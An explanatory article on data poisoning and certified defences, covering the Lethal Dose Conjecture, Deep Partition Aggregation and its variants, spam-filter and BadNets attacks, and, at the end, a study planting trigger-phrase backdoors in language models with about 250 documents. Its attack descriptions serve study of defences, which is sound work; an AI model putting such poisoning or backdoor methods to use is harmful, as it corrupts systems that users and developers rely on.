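# Wang and Feizi on data poisoning: the Lethal Dose Conjecture and temporal robustness

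## Data poisoning and defences that come with a proof

Data poisoning is the insertion or removal of training samples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Two theory papers from the University of Maryland study how much poisoning a learning system can withstand. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (NeurIPS 2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if a task takes n clean samples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of size N. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (NeurIPS 2023), Wang and Feizi propose measuring an attack by how long before the end of data collection it began and how long it lasted, rather than by the number of poisoned samples. A defence can then give guarantees against an unlimited number of poisoned samples, provided the attack starts late enough or is short enough. Both papers build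 on an earlier defence, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA).

### What an attacker can do to a training set

A spam filter is a good place to see the problem, because it learns from mail and anyone can send mail. SpamBayes, a popular filter of the 2000s, scored each word by how often it turned up in spam and in legitimate messages. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed how to turn this against its users. Their attacker writes spam stuffed with ordinary English words. The filter trains on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, and comes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Legitimate mail then starts to disappear from the inbox. With a whole dictionary in each message, 101 attack emails among 10,000 made the filter useless. (They were very long emails. At 2% of the messages, the attack already contained more than six times as many words as all the clean mail together,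 so a count of samples can understate how much an attacker has put in.)

The same researchers tried a narrower attack. For example, a contractor might send a client spam containing a competitor's name, products and staff so that the client's filter blocks the competitor's bid. Against a 5,000-message inbox, 100 such emails made the filter misclassify the target message 32% of the time, even though the attacker had only a 50% chance of guessing each word in it. Spammers also poisoned filters in practice. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described bots that used hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which misled filters that learned from users' votes.

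In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the dictionary attack is *availability poisoning*, which degrades the model on nearly everything, and the contractor's attack is *targeted poisoning*, which changes the answer on a few chosen inputs. Availability attacks usually show up in routine accuracy figures. A targeted attack can leave those figures almost unchanged, which is largely why it is so hard to defend against.

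Attacks also differ in whether the attacker modifies the test input, as he does in a *backdoor* attack. BadNets (2017), the first attack of this kind, put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The model learned to associate the patch with that class, so anyone could then get an image misclassified by adding the patch to it. *Triggerless* attacks, like the two on SpamBayes, change only the training data.

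### Attack size, learners and Θ

In the Maryland papers, Wang and colleagues define the *attack size* as the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns the clean training set into the poisoned one. Adding three samples and deleting two makes an attack of size five. Altering a sample, or just its label, counts as two because it means removing the old version and inserting a new one.

A *learner* is a procedure that turns a training set into a classifier. Training a neural network with fixed settings is a learner, and so is the rule "find the most similar training image and copy its label".

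The *clean-sample requirement*, n, is defined for a single test input, such as a particular photograph of a cat, rather than for a whole data set. It is the smallest number of randomly drawn clean training samples with which some admissible learner labels that input correctly with a fixed probability. The restriction to admissible learners rules out trivial ones, such as a learner that ignores its data and always answers "cat", which would label this photograph correctly with no samples. Among handwritten digits, a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so one would expect the two to tolerate different amounts of poisoning.

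The notation Θ(N/n) means "N/n, up to a constant factor". A quantity is Θ(N/n) if it always lies between a·N/n and b·N/n for two fixed positive numbers a and b that depend on neither N nor n. This describes how the quantity scales with N and n, but doesn't give its value for any one data set. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the ratio is 50, but if the constants are unknown, the true value could be 5 or 500.

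### What a certificate promises

Most defences against poisoning look for suspicious samples or make training less sensitive to them, and researchers judge them by trying attacks. Nelson and colleagues built one that measured how each incoming message affected the filter's accuracy and threw out the harmful ones. In a small trial it caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged no innocent messages. It could not detect any of the contractor's emails, because they harmed a message that had not arrived yet. Testing a defence this way provides evidence only about the attacks tried. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) attribute the growing interest in guarantees to the failure of heuristic defences against attackers who adapt to them.

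A *certified defence* produces a number r, called the certificate, for a given prediction, with a proof that no attack of size r or less can change that prediction. The guarantee covers attacks nobody has invented yet and attackers who know exactly how the defence works.

The certificate is a lower bound, so an attack larger than r may or may not succeed. It also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a model can misclassify an image and still give the same wrong answer under any attack of size r. Experimenters therefore usually report the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified.

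Such a guarantee is *pointwise*: it holds for one test input at a time. An older line of work gives *distributional* guarantees, which bound the average accuracy over many inputs. A distributional guarantee can hold even when no input has a pointwise one. Suppose there are only two test inputs, both classified correctly, and an attacker has enough budget to flip either prediction but not both. Neither input has a certificate at that budget, but the attacker cannot push accuracy below 50%.

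*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Park, Fazel and Dvijotham, 2025) points out that research on certificates has also mostly assumed an attacker who alters the data once, before training starts. That assumption excludes an attacker who watches a model learn from user feedback and adjusts the poison as training continues.

### Deep Partition Aggregation, step by step

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, presented at ICLR 2021, Levine and Feizi (2020) offered what they believed was the first certificate against arbitrary insertions and removals. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still called their approach, partition-based voting, the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

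The algorithm first splits the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and divide by k, and the remainder determines which part the image goes to. Almost any rule will work as long as a sample's part depends only on that sample. Cutting the list into k consecutive blocks would not work, because inserting one image at the top would move every later image down a place and could change every block.

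Next, the same learner trains a separate model on each part alone. Training has to be repeatable, so that identical data always gives an identical model. Neural network training normally involves some randomness, which Levine and Feizi remove by sorting the samples in each part and fixing the random seed.

At prediction time, all k models classify the input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller index (its number in the list of classes) wins. This tie-breaking rule can change the certificate by one.

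The guarantee holds because inserting or removing one sample changes only the part its hash assigns it to. The other k − 1 models train on the same data as before, so they stay the same. One poisoned sample can therefore change at most one vote, and r of them can change at most r votes (fewer if several fall in the same part).

Now let A be the number of votes for the winning class and B the number for some rival. The worst thing a changed vote can do is move from the winner to the rival, which closes the gap by two. After r changes the winner still has at least A − r votes and the rival has at most B + r. If the winner has the smaller index it survives a tie, and so it is safe as long as

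A − r ≥ B + r, which gives r ≤ (A − B)/2.

If the rival has the smaller index, the winner must stay strictly ahead, and the condition becomes

A − r ≥ B + r + 1, which gives r ≤ (A − B − 1)/2.

Round down, repeat for every rival class, and take the smallest result. That is the certificate.

Suppose k = 50, and 40 models label an image "cat" while 10 label it "dog". After 14 changes to the training set, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and "cat" still wins. After 15, it is at worst a 25 to 25 tie. The class with the smaller index wins a tie, so the certificate is 15 if that class is "cat" and 14 if it is "dog". A sixteenth change could make the vote 24 to 26, and "dog" would win. The ensemble therefore tolerates about 15 insertions or removals, or about seven altered images, since each alteration counts as one removal and one insertion.

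The defender can count votes using a training set that may already contain poison, without ever seeing the clean one, because the theorem compares any two training sets. If the certificate is 15 and the attacker made no more than 15 changes, the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee extends to backdoors provided that the trigger does not mislead models trained on clean data. If an ensemble trained on clean data still classifies a cat image as "cat" after the attacker's patch is added, then the vote on the patched image has its own certificate, and a small amount of poison cannot change the result.

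### What the guarantee costs

Each model trains on only about N/k samples. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes, k = 50 leaves 1,000 images per model and k = 1,000 leaves 50. A larger k raises the upper limit on the certificate, which is k/2 even when the vote is unanimous. But models with little data make more mistakes and agree with each other less, which narrows the gap that the certificate depends on. Levine and Feizi describe k as controlling a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

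When data are scarce, the trade-off becomes unworkable. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, looked at Cora-ML, a graph data set in which only some of the nodes have labels. Splitting the labels 281 ways would allow a certificate against up to 140 label changes, but each model would have an average of four labelled examples to learn seven classes.

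The clean-sample requirement limits how large the certificate can be. If the base learner needs n samples to perform well, the parts cannot be much smaller than n, so the number of parts k cannot be much larger than N/n, and the certificate cannot be much larger than N/(2n). Roughly stated, the Lethal Dose Conjecture is that every other defence has the same upper limit, up to a constant factor.

Training k models on k small parts involves about as much data as training one model on everything, so computing time is mainly a concern at prediction, when all k models have to run on every input. To reduce it, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the width of each network's layers by √k. The computation in a typical network grows with the square of its width, so k narrow networks together need about as much computation as the original wide one. The reduction is smaller once the networks are already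 narrow.

DPA's certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single poisoned sample is enough to flip the vote of the model trained on it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that a model may withstand several changed labels before its vote changes, and that a method with access to the models' internals can count this robustness in its certificate.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (ICML 2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi improve on DPA's certificate without looking inside the models. Finite Aggregation splits the data into k·d smaller parts and trains k·d models on overlapping combinations of d parts each, so each model still gets about N/k samples and each sample is used to train d models. Some of those d models may already vote for the rival class, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. For the same vote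 shares, the certificate is never worse than DPA's, but the method requires training d times as many models.

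## The conjecture and the mathematical evidence for and against it

The mathematical support for the Lethal Dose Conjecture consists of proofs for particular tasks. The proofs for two simple discrete tasks are correct. The proof for data drawn from bell curves has a gap, and a short calculation suggests that the conjecture is false for such data unless it is read so loosely that it has little content.

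### The formal statement

Take one test input, x₀, and let y₀ be its most likely label under the clean distribution. Let n be the clean-sample requirement for x₀, taken at a constant probability τ of outputting y₀, such as 0.9. Wang and colleagues conjecture that for every training set size N and every plausible learner, an attacker can change the training set so that

- the learner outputs y₀ with probability at most 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and
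- the expected attack size is at most Θ(1/n)·N.

The attacker is powerful because he knows the clean distribution and the learner, and can both insert and remove samples. The attack size is an average over random draws of the training set, so he can alter some training sets more if he alters others less.

"Plausible" is the paper's word for the admissible learners described earlier. Without this restriction the conjecture would be false, because poison can't affect a learner that ignores its data and happens to be right. Wang and colleagues don't define plausibility in general. They choose a condition for each task, so the conjecture isn't fully specified for a new task until someone supplies one. A typical condition is symmetry. For example, if a plausible learner labels a photograph "cat" with probability 70% and "dog" with probability 30%, swapping the two labels throughout the training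 set must swap those probabilities.

### Why the conjecture would make DPA optimal

The conjecture gives an upper bound on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate, and DPA's certificate gives a matching lower bound. If DPA splits the training set into N/n parts, each model trains on about n samples. If a model trained on that many samples classifies x₀ correctly with probability 0.9, about 90% of the models vote for y₀ and at most 10% vote for any rival. The certificate is half the gap in votes, or about 0.4·N/n. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the vote is about 45 to 5 and DPA tolerates 20 insertions or removals.

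If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor, so DPA is optimal up to a constant when its base learner is the most data-efficient one available. However, n varies from input to input, while the number of models, k, is the same for all inputs. An easy image that takes only 100 samples to learn might withstand about 500 poisoned samples, but 50 models can certify robustness to at most 25. The defender would have to choose k separately for each image to get close to the limit on all of them.

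### Two tasks where the conjecture holds

Wang and colleagues call their first example *bijection uncovering*. It assumes that a perfect feature extractor has already sorted all images into C equally common clusters, one for each class, so the learner only has to find out which name goes with which cluster.

A learner that has seen a labelled sample from x₀'s cluster can label x₀ correctly. If it has seen no samples from that cluster and none from at least one other, at least two labels are unused, and by symmetry it has at most a 50% chance of picking the right one. Its overall chance of being right after n samples is therefore at most 1 − ½(1 − 2/C)ⁿ, so it needs at least about 0.8·C samples to reach 90%.

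To poison this task, the attacker picks a label that the learner rarely gives to x₀ and swaps it with y₀ throughout the training set. By the symmetry condition, the learner then outputs y₀ for x₀ as rarely as it used to output the other label. The swap relabels 2N/C samples on average. Each relabelling counts as two changes, so the attack size is 4N/C, which doesn't affect the scaling. Deleting x₀'s cluster wouldn't work, because the learner could output the one label missing from the training set.

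The other example, *instance memorisation*, has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of m samples before it is likely to have seen x₀, and the attacker only has to delete every copy of x₀, which is N/m samples on average.

Both proofs omit a step that matters later. The lemmas show that n is *at least* of order C in one task and m in the other. But to conclude that an attack of size 2N/C is no larger than a constant times N/n, one needs n to be *at most* of order C. This upper bound is easy to supply for these tasks. A learner that memorises labels, and guesses when it has to, is right 90% of the time after about 2.3·C samples in the first task and 2.3·m in the second, so n is of order C and m respectively.

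In both tasks, the learner can learn about x₀ only from a few rare samples, and one of them is enough. If such samples make up a fraction q of the data, the learner needs about n = 1/q draws to get one, and an attacker needs about qN = N/n changes to spoil them all.

### Telling two distributions apart

Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. If the correct label at x₀ differs between two possible distributions of the data, a learner must in effect work out which distribution its training data came from. The *total variation distance* δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, δ is 0.1.

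They prove two theorems about this distance:

- Any procedure that tells the distributions apart with a fixed degree of confidence needs at least of order 1/δ samples.
- By changing δN samples on average, an attacker can make a training set of size N from one distribution look exactly like a training set from the other.

Both proofs use a *coupling*, a way of drawing a pair of samples, one from each distribution, so that the two differ with probability δ. To couple the two coins, we can toss the fair one and, whenever it lands tails, turn it to heads with probability 20%. This changes 10% of all tosses and gives the same distribution as the 60% coin. Two sequences of n tosses built this way differ with probability at most nδ. A learner can't respond differently to identical data, which gives the lower bound on n. The second theorem follows because an attacker can apply the same procedure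 to the training set.

The two results fit the conjecture's scaling but don't establish it, because the first is again only a lower bound on n. That bound can be very loose. For the coins, it requires only 8 tosses to tell them apart with 90% reliability, when the real number is about 160. The attacker still has to change 10% of the tosses to make the coins indistinguishable, which is 16 in every 160 rather than one.

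### The Gaussian case

The third task is to classify points from C equally common classes, each forming a round Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of unit width. The correct label for x₀ is the class whose centre is nearest. A learner is plausible if, wherever the centres lie, it gives the correct label with probability above 1/C and every other label with probability at most 1/C.

The attacker takes the training samples of the second-nearest class and shifts their centre towards x₀ until it is slightly nearer than the true class's centre. The result looks like clean data from a different task, in which y₀ is the wrong answer. Let Δ be the total variation distance between two clouds whose centres are as far apart as the shift. Using the coupling, the attacker changes only a fraction Δ of one class, or ΔN/C samples. For clean learning, Wang and colleagues prove that n is at least of order C/Δ and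 conclude that the two quantities match as the conjecture requires. (For a small shift g, the correct value of Δ is about 0.4g. The paper's printed formula leaves out a factor of one half that appears in its own lemma.)

Here there is no memorising learner to give an upper bound on n, and a simple example suggests that no such bound exists. The calculation below is original and seems to be unpublished, but it uses only textbook statistics.

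In a one-dimensional example with two classes, x₀ is at 0, the centre of class A is at 1, and the centre of class B is at −(1 + g), where g is small. The centre of class A is nearer to x₀, so A is the correct label.

The natural way to learn from clean data is to average the samples in each class and see which average is closer to 0. The true difference in distance is g. With n/2 samples in each class, the standard error of the measured difference is 2/√n. The method is right 84% of the time when g equals one standard error, which happens at n = 4/g². No plausible learner can do better. If both centres were just over 1 + g/2 from x₀, with B's very slightly nearer, a plausible learner could answer A at most half the time. It must therefore distinguish that arrangement from the true one, and even the best possible statistical test needs 4/g² samples to reach 84%. With g = 0.1, n is about 400,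 and N/n is 0.25% of the training set.

When the training set may be poisoned, the learner can use the median of each class instead of the average, because one extreme sample can move an average arbitrarily far. Inserting or removing one sample moves a median by half a place in the ordered list. In a training set of N samples, there are about 0.2N samples per unit of distance near the centre of a class, so half a place is a distance of about 2.5/N. To close a gap of g, the attacker therefore needs about 0.4·g·N insertions and removals. With g = 0.1, that is 4% of the training set.

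For a million samples, N/n is 2,500, but the median rule withstands just under 40,000 changes (the shortfall is due to sampling error). The conjecture concerns the *expected* attack size and only requires accuracy to fall to 50%, so an attacker could attack only half the time and average about 20,000 changes, which is still eight times N/n. This factor grows without limit as the centres become harder to tell apart, so no fixed constant can cover every value of g. At g = 0.01, N/n is 0.0025% of the data and the median rule withstands about 0.4%, or 160 times as much (80 times in expectation).

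The median rule is a plausible learner in the paper's sense. It treats the classes alike, and moving a class's centre away from x₀ makes the rule less likely to choose that class. If one class is missing from the training set, the rule can compare the other class's median with some fixed distance.

The problem comes from n being much larger than C/Δ (400 rather than 50), not from the paper's attack. Shifting class B by g = 0.1 alters about 2% of the samples, which is an attack size of 4%, the same as the median rule's limit. In terms of n, the lethal dose in this task is about 0.8·N/√n.

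Wang and colleagues' intuition for the conjecture is that if N/n samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain about one of them. One bad sample can be decisive in the discrete tasks. In the Gaussian task, however, each sample is weak evidence, so one bad sample among 400 hardly matters, and it takes about 16 to make a real difference.

DPA holds up better than the conjecture in this task. With 400 samples per part, 84% of the models are right and the certificate is about 0.085% of N. With 16 samples per part, each model is right 58% of the time, but there are so many models that the certificate rises to about 0.5% of N. If the parts stay at 16 samples as g shrinks, DPA remains within a factor of about eight of the best possible defence. DPA is therefore still optimal up to a constant here, but it achieves this by training many poor models rather than N/n good ones.

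### What could be saved

The conjecture is meant to connect robustness to data efficiency, but it does so only if the constants hidden in Θ do not depend on the task. Letting them depend on the task is the best defense against the Gaussian example, because each value of g would then be a separate task with its own constant. But n is a fixed number for any one task, so the conjecture would then mean only that poisoning some fixed share of the data is enough to defeat every learner, which is true of almost any task.

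Weakening the claim is a more useful repair. For the basic problem of telling two known distributions apart, the poison needed is of order δN and n lies between order 1/δ and order 1/δ², so the lethal dose lies between order N/n and order N/√n. The discrete tasks are at the bottom of this range and the Gaussian one is at the top. It is unclear whether something similar holds for classification in general.

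Other researchers have been cautious about the conjecture for different reasons. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the two discrete tasks as rigorously proven, and adds that n is hard to estimate and that the constants can make a big difference in practice. It also notes that n doesn't depend on where an attacker may place his samples, although the damage does. In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to separate handwritten 1s from 7s with 3% poison in its training data. The poison raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points when its pixels had to stay in the normal range, and by 15.6 points when they could be ten times as bright. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, which concerns the best possible learner, because a better learner could discard impossible pixels. But it does show that a particular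 learner's robustness can be far from anything n would predict.

### Worst-case results from learning theory

In a separate line of theory, researchers study how much error an attacker can force when he knows the test input and can replace a fraction η of the training set. The error is averaged over random test inputs. The results depend on the *VC dimension*, d, of the set of rules the learner chooses from, which is the largest number of inputs to which those rules can assign every possible combination of two labels. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, d is 3.

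In the *realizable* setting, some rule in the set makes no mistakes. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, and the learner's *excess error* is its error minus that of the best rule in the set.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021 that if the attacker's share η of the training data shrinks to zero as the training set grows, whatever was learnable without the attacker remains learnable, at least in the realizable setting. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, addressed the case where η stays constant, say at 1%, and showed that the best achievable error in the realizable setting is of order dη. Their defence partitions the training data and takes a majority vote, much like DPA. If each part has about 1/(7η) samples, the error under attack is at most six times that of the base learner trained on one clean part.

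To relate this to N/n, suppose we want the error to be some small ε. Without poison, the best learners have an error of about d/n after n samples, so they need n ≈ d/ε. With poison, the error is about dη, so η can be at most about ε/d, which is about 1/n.

Hanneke and colleagues construct a hard case that is close to instance memorisation. One input has most of the probability, and each of the others has probability η/2. If the test input is a rare one, the attacker is usually allowed enough changes to relabel every copy of it.

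The agnostic setting is harder. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can defeat any deterministic learner on some distribution. For example, suppose the learner sees N tosses of a fair coin and must predict one more, which the attacker has already seen. If the learner predicts by majority vote, the attacker can make it predict the wrong side by changing on the order of √N tosses, because heads and tails are nearly tied. The learner is then wrong almost every time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

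The learner can solve this problem by taking a random subsample of about 1/η tosses and following its majority, which the attacker can't reliably control. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extended the idea to general sets of rules. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises, so a small amount of poison shifts the probabilities only slightly. They proved that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Without poison it is of order √(d/n). An excess error of ε therefore requires n ≈ d/ε² clean samples and allows η ≈ ε²/d, which is 1/n again.

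These theorems are solid and give the conjecture's scaling in both settings, but they concern the worst case over distributions. For any learner there is *some* distribution on which a poisoned fraction of order 1/n is enough to defeat it, so no defence can guarantee more than that on every distribution. The conjecture makes the much stronger claim that the same limit applies to *every* task.

If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 2,500 tosses to identify heads as the likelier side with 84% reliability, so 1/n is 0.04%. To reverse the majority in a very long sequence, an attacker has to change about 1% of the tosses, which is 25 times that fraction. A worst-case guarantee also has to cover a fair coin, on which the same majority vote fails completely.

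## Experiments that bear on the conjecture

The experiments in the 2022 paper test a practical consequence of the conjecture, since an experiment can't easily confirm a limit on every possible defence. If DPA turns data-efficient learners into robust defences, a more data-efficient learner should give a larger certificate.

### Better learners, larger ensembles

Wang and colleagues ran DPA on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. All base models used the same small image network architecture. The baseline used Levine and Feizi's training procedure, and the improved version added AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for distorting training images to make them more varied. For CIFAR-10 they tried rules designed for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For GTSRB they used rules designed for pictures of house numbers.

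On CIFAR-10, both sets of rules let a model match the baseline's accuracy with about half the data. On GTSRB, a quarter to a third was enough. Wang and colleagues then raised k, the number of parts the data is split into, until the accuracy of the base models fell to about that of the baseline's. At similar certified accuracy, DPA could then tolerate attacks about twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on GTSRB.

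They reported no error bars, though they saw the same pattern in all five baseline settings (k = 50, 100 and 250 on CIFAR-10, and 50 and 100 on GTSRB). Besides changing the augmentation, they trained the improved models for 600 or 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so some of the gain may come from the longer training. The experiment therefore can't show how much augmentation alone contributes. This doesn't weaken the argument about data efficiency, because a better training schedule also makes a better learner.

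The doubling is almost simple arithmetic, because DPA's certificate doubles when the number of voters doubles and the vote shares stay the same. The experiment shows that defenders had neglected much better learners that were available. It doesn't test whether some other defence could beat DPA. A defence whose advantage over N/n keeps growing from task to task would be evidence against the conjecture. An attack of about N/n samples that defeats the strongest known defences would support it.

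### A defence that seemed to beat DPA

A comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers comes closest to testing the upper limit. Jia, Cao and Gong proposed these classifiers as certified defences in 2020. In their evaluation, the classifiers tolerated far more poison than DPA did, at least for users who could accept low accuracy on clean data. If DPA is optimal up to a constant, such a large advantage should mean that the rival defence contains a more data-efficient learner.

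Wang and colleagues suggested that the nearest-neighbour defences may have been more robust than DPA because they compared images by a hand-designed summary of the edges in each one, rather than by raw pixels. The summary builds in prior knowledge about images and can't be poisoned, whereas DPA's networks had to learn everything from their small share of the data. Wang and colleagues therefore gave DPA a new base learner that uses the same summary. It finds the training images within a fixed distance of the test image and takes a majority vote of their labels, or abstains if there are none. With this learner, DPA was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences.

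The result fits the conjecture but is weaker evidence than it looks, because DPA can reproduce this particular defence almost by construction. If each part contained a single training image, each model would vote for its own image's label when that image was close enough to the test image, and abstain otherwise. The ensemble's vote would then be identical to that of an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with the same fixed distance. A defence that does not itself count votes, such as the median rule in the Gaussian example, would be a harder test.

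### How many models can vote on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi tried DPA on a larger scale in June 2023. They used ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. To save computation, they made the base networks narrower as k increased. The table gives their results. "Top-100" accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among 100 guesses, which is a much easier task. Prediction times are for 50,000 images.

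| Models (k) | Top-1 accuracy, ensemble | Top-1 accuracy, one base model | Top-100 accuracy, ensemble | Total training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds |
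| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

Training an ensemble took less time than training the single large network, but prediction took up to six times as long. Top-1 accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than the single large network's with three models and 34 points lower with 16. Most of this drop comes from training each model on fewer images rather than from using narrower networks, since a single network as narrow as those in the four-model ensemble still reached 50.7% when trained on all the images.

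Wang and Feizi propose N/n as a rule of thumb for the largest k that preserves accuracy. Here n is the number of images one model needs to get close to the target accuracy across the whole test set. This is easier to measure than the conjecture's n, which is defined for a single input and the best possible learner. A defender can estimate the test-set n by training one base model on a small fraction of the data, which takes about 12 minutes at k = 16.

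The rule relies on an ensemble being only slightly more accurate than its members. This was roughly true where accuracy was high, but at k = 16 voting raised top-1 accuracy from 10.9% to 18.3%, so the rule is somewhat cautious. For top-1 accuracy, it would set the limit below three models. The certificates are very small anyway, since even a unanimous vote of 16 models guarantees a prediction against at most eight changes among 1.28 million images.

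The ensembles did resist some attacks far beyond their certificates. Wang and Feizi tested backdoors with a conspicuous trigger and with a barely visible one. With 32 poisoned images, the conspicuous trigger worked 70% of the time against the single network and 23% of the time against 16 models. With 1,281 poisoned images, the barely visible trigger's success rate fell from 67% to 0.4%. But with 384 poisoned images, the conspicuous trigger worked at least 96% of the time against every ensemble.

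### Getting more out of the same votes

DPA counts only each model's top choice and ignores its scores for the other classes. Suppose that 20 of 50 models vote "cat", 15 vote "dog", and the other 15 are spread evenly over three other animals. The lead is five votes, so the certificate is only 2. But the last 15 models may still score one of "cat" and "dog" clearly above the other.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), also from Maryland, uses that preference. After a first vote, the two leading classes go into a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it gives the higher score. If 12 of the 15 remaining models prefer "cat", it wins by 32 to 18, and the certificate rises to 6 or 7, depending on how ties break (provided that "cat" beats the other three animals at least as clearly). An attacker can defeat "cat" in two ways. He can push two rivals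 ahead of it in the first round, so that it never reaches the second, or get a rival into the second round and make that rival win. The certificate is the smaller of the bounds for these two attacks.

The run-off requires no extra training. It raised the share of test images with correct and certified predictions above plain DPA's by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on GTSRB. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, it also beat Finite Aggregation against attacks of 15 or more samples, using a thirty-second of the training computation. It sometimes did slightly worse against very small attacks, because it counts votes from models with little information about the image. Rezaei and colleagues left out error bars because they considered variation from training noise negligible.

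Their largest gains came from combining the run-off with an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several networks on each part and average their scores. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and an attack size of 20, this combination certified 47.6% of test images, against 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. That figure should be treated with some caution, because it used 32 networks per part and the result with 16 was only 27.5%. In every other setting where they doubled the number of networks, the result changed by less than half a percentage point. Excluding this setting, the largest gain over Finite Aggregation was about 14 points.

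None of this conflicts with the conjecture, which allows a defence to beat DPA by any fixed factor. The run-off and DPA can each certify at most 0.5·k changes. If 90% of the models are right, DPA already certifies 0.4·k, so the run-off can improve on it by at most a quarter. The run-off helps most on inputs where the models are divided.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Many attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than target a particular test input. For them, N/n can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues say that a limit for each input is easy to convert into a limit for a whole distribution of inputs, for example by averaging. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, by Suya, Zhang and colleagues, argues that this treats the attacker as if they could use a separate set of poisoned samples for each input. In fact the attacker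 has to cause errors on many inputs with the same poisoned samples, which may be impossible.

In instance memorisation, an attacker can make the learner forget one of the m inputs by deleting N/m samples, but has to delete half of the training set to make it forget half of the inputs. If m is 1,000, that is 500 times as many samples.

Suya and colleagues also measured how much overall damage known attacks do to linear classifiers that have no defence. They tried four leading attacks on several data sets, each time adding poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one data set, but the data sets differed enormously:

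- For telling apart handwritten 1s and 7s, or 6s and 9s, the error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points.
- For telling photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, it rose by about 9 points.
- For the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email, it rose by more than 30 points.

The attacks also had little effect on Adult, a set of census records. Suya and colleagues attribute most of the variation in the attacks' effect to two properties of the data. A task is robust if its classes are far apart relative to their spread and the attacker has little room to place extreme samples. The first property fits the conjecture well, since well-separated classes should take few samples to learn. A high error rate before the attack was not a reliable sign of vulnerability. When Suya and colleagues made the Enron task easier by removing the emails closest to the decision boundary, the attacks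 still raised the error rate by more than 30 points.

Suya and colleagues are less convincing when they use DPA's certificates to argue that the conjecture exaggerates the danger. With 500 models on CIFAR-10, DPA certifies nothing once 0.5% of the data is poisoned, while the best known attack on overall accuracy, using 3% poison, only lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. But 0.5% of 50,000 images is 250, which is the ceiling on any certificate from 500 models, so the zero is not evidence of how much damage 250 poisoned images would do. Stronger attacks may also exist, though Suya and colleagues doubt that one could reduce accuracy to zero with so little poison.

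None of these experiments compares the outcome of an attack with N/n, which would require knowing n.

### A few hundred documents

At first sight, the most direct challenge to the conjecture comes from large language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

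The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

In most of these runs, the larger models were trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size might have offset the dilution of the poison. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

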